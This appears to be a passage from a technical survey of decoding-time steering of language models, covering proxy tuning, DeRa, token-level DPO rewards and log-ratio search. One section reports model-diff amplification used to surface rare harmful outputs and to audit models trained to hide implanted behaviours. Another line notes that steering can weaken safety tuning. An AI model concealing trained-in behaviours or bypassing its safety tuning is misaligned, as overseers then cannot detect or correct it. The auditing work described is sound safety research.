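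Each token requires one run of the large model and one of each small model. A 70B Llama-2 model steered by a 7B pair produced 6.1 tokens per second on the Reddit questions, compared with 9.3 for the tuned 70B model alone. Speculative decoding raised the steered model's speed to 15.1 tokens per second, about 2.5 times as fast, without changing the output. The small tuned model drafts several tokens, and the other two models then check them all at once, which is much faster than generating them one by one. If the steered model would have chosen a different token, generation goes back to that point. Drafted tokens are usually kept because the small tuned model and the steered model agree closely at most positions. In an answer about the calories in a cup of cauliflower, for example, the large model mainly changed a number.

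### Proxy tuning

Alisa Liu, the first author of *DExperts*, reached the same formula by adapting that method. In *Tuning Language Models by Proxy* (January 2024), Liu, Han and colleagues replaced the toxic model with an untuned one and the non-toxic model with a tuned one. They used the untuned and chat versions of Llama-2 7B to steer the untuned 70B model, and tested the result on standard benchmarks.

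| Test | 70B untuned | 7B chat | 70B steered | 70B chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended instructions, win rate | 3.7% | 82.5% | 88.0% | 90.4% |
| Arithmetic word problems, correct | 9.6% | 23.0% | 32.0% | 51.8% |
| Toxic continuations (lower is better) | 67.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Misleading questions, multiple choice | 42.3% | 55.9% | 59.2% | 68.3% |
| Misleading questions, true and informative | 53.9% | 81.3% | 85.1% | 79.6% |

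Liu and colleagues report that proxy tuning closes, on average, 88% of the gap between the untuned and the directly tuned 70B model, and 91% at 13B. The average covers a wide range, from about half the gap for arithmetic to more than the whole gap in the last row. It also overstates the effect of steering. By the same formula, the 7B chat model would close about 76% of the gap on its own, because almost any chat model does far better on these tests than an untuned one. When gains are measured from the small chat model upwards, as Mitchell and colleagues did, steering achieved about 70% of the possible gain on open-ended instructions, 31% on arithmetic and 27% on multiple choice. The 88% and the earlier figure of nearly 70% therefore measure different things.

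In the last row, the steered model was truthful in 92.3% of its answers to misleading questions, compared with 85.8% for the chat model, and the two were almost equally informative. The team suggests that changing a model's weights can damage its knowledge, whereas steering leaves it intact. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't rule out other explanations, such as differences in how the 7B and 70B chat models were tuned.

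Steering did less for programming. A 7B model specialised in Python solved 68.9% of one set of problems by itself. When it steered the larger models, the 70B model solved 70.7% and the 13B model solved 65.7%. On a second set, the specialist beat both steered models. Regrouping the formula gives the small tuned model plus the difference between the large and small untuned models, which is contrastive decoding applied to a specialist. On this view, the large model helps only if larger-scale general pretraining adds something the specialist lacks, and Liu and colleagues suspect that for code it doesn't.

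The effect of steering also varied from token to token. In arithmetic answers, it changed the probabilities on the left of an equals sign, where the model sets up a calculation, more than twice as much as on the right, where only one result is correct. In answers to misleading questions, it most strongly promoted words from phrases such as "is a common myth". Steering could also pass on a format that the large models had never been trained on. After the researchers tuned a small model to put four hash marks before each final answer, more than 99.7% of the steered models' answers had them.

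### The error from normalising at every token

The theory behind emulated fine-tuning concerns whole answers. If the small pair's log-ratio is the reward and the large untuned model is the reference, the ideal distribution is

π*(y | x) = π_large(y | x) × [π_small tuned(y | x) / π_small untuned(y | x)] / Z(x)

Since nobody can compute Z(x), the practical methods normalise at each token instead. Multiplying their formula over all the tokens of an answer gives the same numerator as the exact distribution. But the denominator becomes Z₁ × Z₂ × Z₃ and so on, and each of these depends on the tokens already chosen, so different answers are divided by different amounts rather than by the same Z(x).

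Adding a second word shows the effect. Suppose that all three models always continue "Until" with "done" and "Boil" with "it". After "Eight", the large model gives "minutes" a probability of 0.9 and "hours" 0.1. The small untuned model gives each 0.5, and the small tuned model gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The tuned-to-untuned ratios are 1.8 and 0.2, so Z₂ is 0.9 × 1.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 1.64. After "Until" or "Boil", Z₂ is 1.

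| Answer | Large × ratio | Exact divisor | Exact result | Token-by-token divisor | Token-by-token result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Until done" | 0.240 | 1.324 | 0.181 | 0.940 | 0.255 |
| "Eight minutes" | 0.972 | 1.324 | 0.734 | 1.542 | 0.631 |
| "Eight hours" | 0.012 | 1.324 | 0.009 | 1.542 | 0.008 |
| "Boil it" | 0.100 | 1.324 | 0.076 | 0.940 | 0.106 |

The exact distribution begins with "Eight" 74% of the time, because that opening leads to a continuation that is both likely and highly rewarded. The token-by-token method begins with it only 64% of the time, because it chooses the first word without accounting for what follows. Correcting this would require estimating the reward still to come after each possible word. Mitchell and colleagues note that the token-by-token shortcut is similar to treating the log-ratio as an advantage, which is the change in expected reward from adding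 one token.

The method is exact when the large untuned model and the small untuned model are the same and the strength is one. The reference probabilities then cancel, every normaliser Zₜ equals 1, and the formula returns the tuned model. Errors come from combining different models or changing the strength, and they can accumulate. If the normalisers along one answer are on average 1% larger than those along another, then after 300 tokens the method has divided the first answer's probability by about 20 times as much as the second's.

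### Changing the strength

A team led by a different Liu arrived at the same arithmetic while trying to avoid repeated training (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024, *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*). Developers rarely know the best value of β in advance, and trying ten values normally means training ten models. The team's method, DeRa, gets all ten from one trained model.

In the formula for the optimal model, replacing β by β/λ raises exp(r/β) to the power λ. The exponential is proportional to the ratio of the tuned and reference models, so

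π for β/λ ∝ π_ref × (π_tuned / π_ref)^λ = π_tuned^λ × π_ref^(1−λ)

This is a geometric mixture of the two models. A λ of 0 gives the reference model, 1 gives the tuned model, and 2 gives the model that training with half the KL penalty would produce. In the earlier example with three egg answers and β = 1, tuning changed the probabilities from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.179, 0.292 and 0.529. With λ = 2 they become 0.037, 0.163 and 0.801, the same as if training had used β = 0.5.

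The equivalence is exact for whole answers if the tuned model is the true optimum. But DeRa mixes the logits at each token, adding λ times the tuned model's to (1 − λ) times the reference model's, which introduces the normalisation error whenever λ is not 0 or 1. To see how much this matters, the team trained separate models at several values of β and compared them with the steered ones. In a summarisation task that rewarded only a certain length, steered and retrained models earned similar rewards and wrote summaries of similar lengths. They also performed similarly on Reddit posts, with a larger model and an AI judge, even at strengths of 2, 5 and 10. Some strengths above one beat the original tuned model, so its β had been too high. Retrained models aren't true optima either, so the comparison measures how well steering predicts the results of retraining, which is what a developer choosing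 β needs to know.

Steering too strongly exposes flaws in the reward. Liu and colleagues tuned a model to rewrite lists of arguments as prose without adding anything. At a strength of 0.011 the model added claims of its own, and at 2 it mostly succeeded. At 5 it copied the arguments word for word, which satisfies a reward for adding nothing but makes poor prose, and it also added stray characters. The proxy-tuning experiments showed a milder trade-off. As the strength rose from 0.2 to 2, answers to misleading questions became steadily more truthful, but they were most informative at 0.4, perhaps because stronger steering made the model decline to answer.

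### Amplifying a difference to find rare behaviours

Strengths above one are also useful for inspecting a model. Training sometimes teaches a model something its developers didn't intend, and if the behaviour appears once in 10,000 answers, ordinary testing will probably miss it. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification*, published in 2025 by a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, proposes exaggerating whatever the training changed:

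amplified logits = logits after + α × (logits after − logits before)

This is DeRa with λ = 1 + α. Goodfire's researchers fine-tuned a small Llama model on medical advice, 5% of which was bad, and then asked it an unrelated question about a marriage. Without amplification, about 1 answer in 10,000 was harmful. With α at 0.3, 1 in 30 was harmful, and the answers remained coherent. In another test, they compared a model before and after the first 5% of a reinforcement learning run. The partly trained model refused a certain request all 50,000 times, but the amplified version complied once in 25. The fully trained model later complied once in 100.

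Others soon adopted the technique. Anthropic's September 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which describes the model's testing, has a section on it that *Diff Mining* (2026) cites. At the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* reported a test on 56 models with implanted behaviours that they had been trained not to disclose. Amplifying differences in logits did as well as a method that analyses the models' weights. It also worked when a model with a safety prompt replaced the original untuned model.

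Goodfire warns that amplification finds behaviours but overestimates their frequency. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, found a way to recover the real rate. In their main example, they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to write code that compares two secret strings in the same amount of time whatever they contain. Very occasionally the model writes a plain equality test instead, whose running time can leak information. Measuring the rates directly in the original and fine-tuned models took a few hundred thousand samples.

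Their method steers along the log-ratio of the two models until the failure is common enough to count. In one batch of 1,024 samples, 124 failed. To extrapolate from there, the researchers need to know how quickly the failure rate changes with the strength α. For any fixed answer, the slope of its log-probability is

the sum, over its tokens, of (log-ratio of the token − average log-ratio at that position)

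The average over the steered model's next-token probabilities is the slope of log Zₜ. Averaging the whole sum over the sampled failures gives the slope of the log failure rate, and extrapolating back along a straight line with that slope gives an estimate for the real models. In 37 of 41 test cases, the estimate was within a factor of three of the direct measurement. The method needed at most about a thousand labelled samples, even for failures as rare as 1 in 100,000.

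Token-by-token normalisation does no harm here, because every Zₜ equals 1 at the two values of α that reproduce the original and fine-tuned models, and the steered models are used only to study those two. The straight line is a bigger assumption. At any one position, the log-odds between two tokens change linearly with α, but a failure rate adds up the probabilities of many different answers and need not follow a line. Reichherzer and colleagues found a nearly straight stretch by experiment, and they have to locate it again for each fine-tuned model. They also explain that strengths can't be compared across models because α is measured in units of the difference each training run produced. Goodfire likewise used a strength of 0.3 in one experiment and 20 in another, where the two models were still very similar.

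### Combining several log-ratios

A user can balance goals without retraining by adding log-ratios from different tuned models. Mitchell and colleagues tuned one 7B model for helpfulness and another for harmlessness, then mixed their log-ratios in varying proportions. Helpfulness and harmlessness traded off smoothly as the proportions changed, and applying the same mixtures to the 70B base model improved both.

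Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, worked out the general case. Suppose that two models come from the same reference model, trained with the same β on rewards r₁ and r₂, and a user wants the reward w₁r₁ + w₂r₂. The optimum is

π* ∝ π_ref × (π₁ / π_ref)^w₁ × (π₂ / π_ref)^w₂

If the weights add up to one, the reference model cancels and leaves π₁^w₁ × π₂^w₂, so the user needs only the tuned models. Shi and colleagues avoid Z(x) by looking for a single best answer instead of a distribution, since dividing every answer's score by the same number doesn't change which one ranks highest. Finding that answer would still require a search over all possible texts, so their algorithm greedily picks the best token at each step and has the same short-sightedness as the other methods.

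Shi and colleagues compared combining the tuned models' predictions with averaging their weights, which takes less compute because only one model has to run. With helpfulness, harmlessness and humour equally weighted, combining predictions gave 12.8% more reward than averaging weights. Training a new model for each mixture still gave a better balance between harmlessness and humour, but took much more compute. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that reward scores alone are incomplete evidence, because a model can score highly by exploiting the scorer. They couldn't measure their method's KL divergence from the reference model, because it produces one text per prompt and no sampling distribution, so they offered example texts instead.

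### Practical limits

All these methods need the target model's probabilities for a large part of the vocabulary at every step, and companies that sell access to a model may not provide them. When Liu and colleagues steered GPT-3.5 with a pair of small models trained on recent news, OpenAI's interface returned only five probabilities and could not continue a partial answer, so they had to limit the test to multiple-choice questions. Accuracy rose from 54.2% to 56.5%. The small model had also trained on articles retrieved for the test questions, so the experiment is better evidence that steering works with limited access to the target model's probabilities than that it keeps a model up to date.

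A small pair adds little time or memory to running a very large target, but DeRa runs two models of equal size and so doubles both. "Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models", which introduced DeRa, suggests using steering to find a good value of β and then training one model with that value. Steering can also weaken a model's safety tuning.

Rare tokens cause problems here, as they did in contrastive decoding. Emulated fine-tuning uses the ratio of the large untuned model's probability for a token to the small untuned model's, and this ratio can become huge when both give the token a very low probability and neither models it well. Mitchell and colleagues tried leaving the small tuned model's scores for such tokens unadjusted. The mildest version of this filter reduced factual errors from 0.300 to 0.289 per answer, but two stricter versions raised them to about 0.35, and helpfulness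 barely changed. They describe the benefit as mild, though it may be no more than noise.

The models must also share a vocabulary, since the formula combines the probabilities of the same token under all three. This usually limits a developer to models from one family. Some later methods remove this requirement. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025), for example, works with bytes instead of tokens, so it can steer Llama-3.1-8B with a 1B pair from the OLMo 2 family. The steered model gets better results than either the untuned Llama or the small tuned model.

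### Tests on newer models

The original experiments used chat models from 2023, and much of what they transferred was a style of answering. Reasoning models, which write long solutions and check their own work, are a harder test because the steering has to stay useful over thousands of tokens. In *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training*, Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues (2025) steered Qwen2.5-32B with a 1.5B model that had learned to reason from the outputs of the much larger DeepSeek-R1. This raised the 32B model's average score on six mathematics, science and programming benchmarks by 21.5% in relative terms.

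On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong school students, the target alone solved 14.6% of the problems and the small reasoning model solved 16.2%. With steering, the target solved 22.5%. A 32B model trained directly on the same kind of reasoning solved 45.8%. Over all six benchmarks, steering closed 30% of the gap to that model, and 45% of the gap to a weaker one trained on only a thousand examples. On the 2025 contest, the steered model scored 19.2%, barely above the small reasoning model's 18.8%. Steering takes less compute than training the large model, but it provides only part of the benefit and does not replace that training for difficult reasoning.

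Zhang and colleagues also trained the small model further with DPO, using pairs of answers, one from the small model and one from the target, in which only one was right. The relative gain rose to 24.2%, but the programming score fell, probably because all the training pairs came from mathematics. They also steered models from three other families by matching each token to the most similarly spelled one in the other vocabulary, with gains of up to 25.9 percentage points on a set of mathematics problems.

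They also tried to transfer the effect of reinforcement learning to a 32B model that could already reason. Its score rose from 45.8% to 47.5% on the 2024 AIME, only four more correct answers in 240 attempts, and from 35.0% to 37.9% on the 2025 contest. In *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) build the same three-model sum from Qwen3 models and train the large model to match it, so the small pair is not needed after training.

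## April 2024: What the ratio says about single tokens

Most of these steering methods apply the log-ratio one token at a time, but the derivation of DPO doesn't justify that. The derivation treats a whole answer as a single choice, but the answer's log-ratio is a sum with one term per token. If an answer scores 3, one token may contribute 5 and another −2. It isn't obvious that these individual numbers mean anything, since many other sets of numbers also add up to 3.

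Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, showed that if the tuned model is optimal, each term measures how much a token changes the expected reward. Zhong, Shan and colleagues (2024), in *DPO Meets PPO*, independently derived the same identity that month.

### Treating each token as an action

Both papers describe writing as a series of choices. The state s is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, the action a is the next token, and the next state is s with a appended. Each token can receive a reward r(s, a). In ordinary preference training, this reward is zero for every token except the last, which receives the reward for the whole answer.

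The value V(s) is the most that a policy can expect to earn from state s onwards, after subtracting the KL penalty. Once the answer has ended, the value is zero. The Q-value Q(s, a) describes the prospects after a particular token, and the Bellman equation, the standard recursion in reinforcement learning, connects it to the value of the next state:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + β log π_ref(a | s) + V(next state)

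The middle term is the reference model's part of the KL penalty. The optimal policy chooses tokens with probability

π*(a | s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s)) / β)

and V(s) is the number that makes these probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms gives β log π* = Q − V. Substituting the Bellman equation for Q and moving the reference term to the left gives

β log [π*(a | s) / π_ref(a | s)] = r(s, a) + V(next state) − V(s)

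The right-hand side is the token's advantage, which is its immediate reward plus the change in value it causes. The immediate reward is usually zero for every token except the last, so β times the log-ratio is the change in value. Cao and colleagues' 2021 formula has the same form, with an entropy bonus instead of the KL penalty.

When the terms for a whole answer are added up, the intermediate values cancel because each appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The sum is the total reward minus V(prompt), where V(prompt) equals β log Z(x) from the original derivation. As before, this constant cancels between two answers to the same prompt, which leaves the ordinary DPO loss.

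### A tree with four answers

Suppose that an answer has two tokens. The first is A or B, the second is a or b, and the reference model gives each option a probability of one half. With β = 1, the rewards are 2 for Aa, 0 for Ab, and 1 for both Ba and Bb. Opening with A is a gamble, while B is safe. Working backwards from the rewards gives the values:

V(A) = log(½e² + ½e⁰) = 1.434

V(B) = log(½e¹ + ½e¹) = 1

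V(start) = log(½e^1.434 + ½e¹) = 1.240

The log-ratio of the first token is V(A) or V(B) minus V(start). The log-ratio of the second token is the final reward minus V(A) or V(B).

| Answer | Reward | First token's log-ratio | Second token's log-ratio | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aa | 2 | 0.194 | 0.566 | 0.760 |
| Ab | 0 | 0.194 | −1.434 | −1.240 |
| Ba | 1 | −0.240 | 0 | −0.240 |
| Bb | 1 | −0.240 | 0 | −0.240 |

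The token scores in each answer sum to its reward minus 1.240. Token A gets a positive score before any reward has arrived, because the best answer starts with A. It keeps that score even if the answer ends as Ab, and only b is penalized for the worse result. After B, both second tokens lead to the same reward, so both score zero.

"A" is the better opening for the tuned model because that model follows it with "a" about 88% of the time. If the reference model wrote the second token instead, the average reward would be 1 after either opening.

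Rafailov and colleagues point out that tokens sampled from the reference model score below zero on average wherever the two models differ, because the average log-ratio equals minus a KL divergence. After A, for example, the two log-ratios average −0.434 when weighted by the reference model's probabilities. Text sampled from the reference model therefore tends to have a negative total, and a token slightly below zero need not be a mistake.

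### Many token rewards, one optimum

The tree's rewards could also arrive earlier. Suppose A earns 5 immediately, and the second token then earns −3 if it is a and −5 if it is b. Aa still totals 2 and Ab still totals 0, so labellers who judge whole answers would make the same choices, and the optimal policy would be the same.

This is an example of potential-based shaping. It takes any function Φ of the state and changes the reward to

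r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + Φ(next state) − Φ(s)

Φ(s) is an amount added to the reward when the policy enters state s and subtracted when it leaves. In the example, Φ is 5 at A and zero everywhere else. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that changing the reward this way does not affect the optimal policy. Rafailov and colleagues added that it does not affect the Bradley–Terry preferences either, provided that both answers start from the same prompt and run to their end. The log-ratio is the version of the reward in which Φ at each state equals the state's value, V(s).

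The paper concludes that a log-ratio can represent any token-level reward, up to shaping. But we can't tell from the models which words the labellers liked, because comparisons of whole answers can't distinguish a reward of 5 for token A from a reward of zero. The triviality objection also applies to single tokens. The paper notes that any language model's logits are optimal Q-values for some token reward. How close the learned advantages come to those of the labellers' reward depends on the training data.

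### Do the wrong words stand out?

Rafailov and colleagues tested the idea on a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model they had trained with DPO to summarise Reddit posts. In one post, someone had asked for a salary between $38,000 and $45,000 and received an offer of $38,000 for an entry-level job. The researchers took a correct summary, changed the offer to "250k" and the job to a "management position", and coloured each token by its log-ratio.

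The false salary and the false job title stood out, while the scores of the other tokens changed little. The theory predicts this pattern, since the first error should lower the expected reward at once, the ordinary words after it should not lower it further, and the second error should lower it again. In two other summaries, the wrong tokens "busted knee" and "iPhone" stood out.

The researchers describe this evidence as qualitative and call for a larger study. They had inserted blatant errors that contradicted the post, and they did not count correct detections or false alarms. A few months later, *Bridging and Modeling Correlations in Pairwise Data for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) coloured the tokens of another pair of answers and concluded that DPO had a limited ability to provide precise token-level preferences.

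### Token scores as a reward for reinforcement learning

Training a model on the token scores is a more demanding test. PPO normally receives the reward model's grade only at the last token, so the credit due to earlier tokens has to be estimated during training. Zhong and colleagues instead supplied a DPO model's log-ratio at every token. They kept the usual KL penalty and added a grade from a small reward model at the end, which helped prevent extremely long or short answers.

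Their theoretical argument for frequent rewards is based on how many answers a learner must try. With A possible tokens at each of H positions, a learner that sees only whole-answer grades may have to try all A^H answers. A learner that sees exact token rewards can reject a bad beginning and skip every answer that starts with it. In their example with two tokens and three positions, this reduces the number of answers from eight to four. Shaping can therefore matter in practice by making the optimum easier to find, even though it doesn't change the optimum.

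They tested this with Llama-3-8B on two benchmarks in which an AI judge compares a model's answers with those of a version of GPT-4. Replacing ordinary PPO with their method raised the win rate from 12.9% to 22.5% on AlpacaEval 2 and from 15.6% to 21.4% on Arena-Hard. Their method also matched PPO's performance with an eighth of the data.

These gains don't show that the token scores assign credit correctly. Without the final grade, this training would ideally produce the DPO model with a different regularization strength, as in DeRa. The improvement could therefore come from a better regularization strength, the second reward model, practice on the model's own answers, or faster learning.

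Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Discriminative Policy Optimization for Token-Level Reward Models*, compared the DPO log-ratio with other token scores on mathematics. In one word problem they examined closely, the log-ratio gave high scores to line breaks in both the right and the wrong solution, but not to important tokens such as "$7" and "$133". They attribute this to using one network both to generate text and to score it, since a confident model can give a high probability to a wrong token. The DPO loss may also leave such errors uncorrected, because the line-break scores in the two answers cancel when the loss compares them.

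Their alternative, Q-RM, is a separate network that scores tokens but doesn't generate text. It learns from the same whole-answer preference pairs. They trained each type of scorer from a 70B Llama model, then used it to train a 3B one with PPO and with a simpler algorithm, REINFORCE. The table gives the average percentage of problems solved at the first attempt on two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH. Before reinforcement learning, the 3B model solved 45.3%.

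| Source of the reward | PPO | REINFORCE |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-answer reward model | 46.7 | 48.6 |
| DPO log-ratio for each token | 48.0 | 47.6 |
| Q-RM score for each token | 52.6 | 53.3 |

The log-ratio scored about one point higher than the whole-answer grade with one algorithm and about one point lower with the other. Q-RM clearly beat both. But on GSM8K, Q-RM was less accurate than either at picking the right answer out of a pair. Accuracy on pairs tests only the sum of the token scores, and the same sum can be split among the tokens in many ways, so high accuracy is poor evidence that the right tokens got the credit.

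### An advantage for which model?

Using a 70B pair to train a 3B model has a further problem. A token's log-ratio is its advantage if the tuned 70B model writes the rest of the response. The opening of an ambitious proof may deserve a high score if a strong model will finish it, but not if a weak one will.

Suppose a different model chooses A and B equally often in the tree, but chooses a after A only 10% of the time. Its average reward is 0.2 after A and 1 after B. Repeating the calculation with this model as the reference gives V(A) = log(0.1e² + 0.9e⁰) = 0.494 and V(start) = 0.779.

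| First token | Advantage for the original pair | Advantage for the other model |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.194 | −0.285 |
| B | −0.240 | 0.221 |

The signs are reversed, so steering this model with the original pair would push it towards A, the wrong first token. The pair would also raise the probability of a as the second token from 10% to 45%, but the average reward after A would still be only 0.90.

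This affects emulated fine-tuning and proxy tuning. Rafailov and colleagues show that the small pair's ratio is the exponential of the small tuned model's advantage. The ratio for each word depends on what the small model could do next, so it may be too low for an opening that only the large model can complete. The error is likely to be small when the two models would continue similarly, as they might in a polite chat answer, and larger in a long calculation.

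When an answer is complete, nothing remains to be written, so Aa beats Ba by one point whichever model wrote them. If the pair has learned the right reward, it can therefore grade another model's finished answers, even where its scores for that model's half-finished answers are misleading.

Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 8B models in both roles, and Q-RM still did better than the log-ratio. This suggests that a difference in size between the models isn't the log-ratio's only weakness.

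Token scores can still be useful to a different model. *Selective Preference Optimization via Token-Level Reward Function Estimation* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used a pair of 1.1B models to choose training tokens for models of up to 13B. It kept the 30% of tokens with the highest log-ratios in each chosen answer and the 30% with the lowest in each rejected answer, then trained the larger model on only those tokens. The scores only have to pick out useful tokens in existing text, which is easier than predicting how well the larger model would continue.

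Training on selected tokens raised the 13B Llama-2 chat model's win rate on Arena-Hard from 12.0% to 15.5%, while DPO on all tokens raised it to 13.5%. SimPO, a variant of DPO, is a fairer comparison because it also corrects for length and uses no reference model in the loss. It reached 14.7%, 0.8 points below the selected-token method. The gains were less consistent in mathematics and programming, perhaps because training on scattered tokens interrupts the chain of reasoning.

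The quality of the scorer mattered. When Yang and colleagues trained the small pair on less than 70% of the preference data, the 13B model did worse on AlpacaEval 2 than it had with no further training. Very small scorers also gave most tokens similar scores, which made the important ones hard to identify.

### Weighting tokens inside the DPO loss

Token scores can also change how much each token counts in DPO training. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *TGDPO*, first train an ordinary DPO model and record its score r̂ for each token, which is β times the log-ratio. They then train a new model with the DPO loss, but multiply each token's term by a weight:

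weight in the chosen answer = 1 + α · r̂

weight in the rejected answer = 1 − α · r̂

With α at 0.5, a token with a score of 0.4 gets a weight of 1.2 in a chosen answer and 0.8 in a rejected one. Training therefore concentrates on high-scoring tokens in chosen answers and low-scoring tokens in rejected ones. If every weight is 1, the loss is the ordinary DPO loss.

Zhu and colleagues derive this loss by giving each token its own KL penalty. They treat the beginnings of answers as if they came from a fixed dataset, although these depend on the policy being trained. They also drop the normalisers, on the grounds that these don't depend on that policy. Dropping them leaves the direction of improvement unchanged for a single pair of answers, but changes how strongly each pair counts when there are many. Zhao, Wang and Wu (2026) use a similar loss in *Se-DPO*. They say that the normalisers generally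 don't cancel and call the result an approximation.

The intermediate values cancel only if every token has the same weight. In the tree, doubling the weight of every second token would change the sum for Aa from 0.760 to 1.326 and leave Ba at −0.240, a gap of 1.566, although the rewards differ by 1. Training with unequal weights fits the weighted sum to the labels, so the plain log-ratio loses its usual justification as a reward.

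TGDPO did well as a training method. Zhu and colleagues tested it in four settings, using three models of 2B to 8B parameters and labelling the data in two ways for the largest. It beat DPO on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard in all four, by 1.7 to 6.2 percentage points. On MT-Bench, a set of conversations that an AI judge also grades, its win rate was higher in three settings and lower in one. It was also easier to train. When they continued training until the loss levelled off, DPO's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 41.7% to 30.7%, while TGDPO's stayed at 43.9%.

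The TGDPO paper also tested token scores from a worse DPO model, one that won 34.8% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2 instead of 41.7%. With these scores, TGDPO reached 42.8% on AlpacaEval 2 and the same 34.3% as before on Arena-Hard. The paper presents this as robustness, which is convenient for developers. But if worse scores help almost as much, some of the benefit may come from uneven weights speeding up training rather than from accurately crediting individual tokens.

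Zhao and colleagues question whether one fixed set of scores is enough. They followed the log-ratios through a DPO run and found that the tokens with the largest scores early in training overlapped by only 56% with those late in training. The scores also fluctuated more where the reference model was less certain about the next token (rank correlation 0.86). A large score may reflect a learned preference or just an unstable estimate.

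After a short warm-up, their method uses a small network to recalculate the weights at every step from the size of each token's score and the reference model's uncertainty. With an 8B Llama model and one of the two labelling methods, it reached a win rate of 50.6% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 42.5% for TGDPO and 40.8% for DPO. But the average grade on MT-Bench fell to 6.9 out of 10, from 7.9 before preference training, while DPO scored 8.2. Zhao and colleagues do not explain this trade-off. They also acknowledge that shaping allows other token scores, and they use the log-ratio by convention.

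*TokenRatio* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) assumes a Bradley–Terry preference between possible next tokens after every beginning of an answer, instead of dividing a preference between whole answers among their tokens. It reports better and more varied answers than earlier methods. Its data still consists of comparisons between whole answers, so the split between tokens comes from the assumption, not from labellers' judgements of individual words.

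## 2024 onwards: Searching for answers with a high ratio

If a token's log-ratio measures how much that token changes the expected reward, a program can use log-ratios to compare several partial answers and continue only the best. Token-level steering builds a single answer, adjusting the probabilities and picking one token at a time. A search keeps several answers open, but it generates text that it later discards. Researchers have tried scoring the text in such a search either by its probability under the tuned model or by its log-ratio.

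### Likelihood search as reward search

In *From r to Q*, Rafailov and colleagues showed that looking for text that is likely under the tuned model already amounts to looking for reward. A search returns a single text, and a policy that always returns that text gives it a probability of one, so the log π in the KL penalty is zero. The search should therefore maximise the reward plus β log π_ref. If it looks only a few tokens ahead, the value V stands in for what comes later:

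sum over the tokens of [r(s, a) + β log π_ref(a | s)] + V(state after the last token)

The formula for a token's log-ratio can be rearranged to

r(s, a) + β log π_ref(a | s) = β log π*(a | s) + V(s) − V(next state)

When this is added up along the path, the intermediate values cancel, as they did for a whole answer. The last one cancels the V at the end of the objective, which leaves

V(prompt) + β × (log-probability of the tokens under π*)

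V(prompt) is the same for every candidate, so the best candidate is the one to which the tuned model assigns the highest probability. Ordinary beam search on the tuned model looks for that candidate without a reward model or the reference model.

Rafailov and colleagues tested this on Reddit summaries, using Pythia models they had trained with DPO at three values of β. On 256 held-out posts, GPT-4 compared each summary with the one human labellers had preferred. Keeping five beams instead of one raised the win rate by 10 to 15%. With more than five beams, the summaries became extremely long and the win rate fell, even though GPT-4 tends to favour long answers. Rafailov and colleagues interpreted this as over-optimisation, meaning the search had found texts that the learned reward overrates.

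The gain didn't carry over to general instructions. In *Weak-to-Strong Search*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024) ran the same kind of beam search on four Llama chat models, with 4 or 16 beams. Win rates against GPT-4-turbo rose by at most half a percentage point in some cases and fell by up to one point in others.

Likelihood search also favours answers that were already probable under the reference model. In the egg example from the first section, "Until it is done" had a log-probability of −3.22 and a reward of 0.5, while the eight-minute answer had −6.43 and 2. With β = 1, the search objective is −2.72 for the vague answer and −4.43 for the useful one. Even a perfectly tuned model would therefore give the vague answer 5.5 times the probability of the useful one, and a likelihood search would return it. *Alignment-Aware Decoding* derives the general condition that the search prefers the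 worse answer whenever its advantage in reference log-probability exceeds its shortfall in reward divided by β. Searching for a high log-ratio removes this bias, because subtracting log π_ref leaves only the reward and a constant. It also removes the preference for ordinary text, so the search needs another way to favour it.

### Two references in one objective

Zhou and colleagues, at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, get that pull from the target model. Weak-to-strong search looks for a policy π that will

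maximise the average of log π_tuned(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x), while keeping KL(π ‖ π_target) below a limit

The average is over answers that π generates. In DPO, one reference model both defines the reward and limits how far the answers can differ from its own. Here, the small untuned model, π_ref, defines the reward, and the large target model sets the limit, so a small tuned–untuned pair can supply the reward for any target. β and Z(x) drop out, as in any ranking of answers to one prompt.

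Preference-based search methods usually get a reward only when the answer is complete, so many train a separate value network to judge unfinished text. Training that network can be as hard as fine-tuning the large model. The log-ratio can replace it, because β times the log-ratio equals V(partial answer) − V(prompt) for an unfinished answer and the reward minus V(prompt) for a finished one. Beam search is often short-sighted because it keeps the candidates with the most reward so far, however they are likely to turn out. With the log-ratio, the score so far is an estimate of how well the answer will turn out, and finished and unfinished answers are both scored relative to V(prompt).

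But this value assumes that the small tuned model, not the target, will write the rest. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the searched policy may not achieve this value and treat it as an approximation.

### Chunk-level beam search

The algorithm has three settings: W, the number of partial answers to keep; K, the number of continuations to try for each; and L, the chunk length in tokens. It works as follows.

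1. Start with W copies of the prompt, each with an empty answer.
2. For each partial answer, let the target model sample K continuations of L tokens. Leave answers that are already finished as they are.
3. Score all the resulting candidates, up to W × K of them. The score is the log-ratio of the whole answer so far under the small pair, not just of the new chunk.
4. Keep the W candidates with the highest scores and discard the rest.
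5. Repeat from step 2 until all W answers are finished, then return the one with the highest score.

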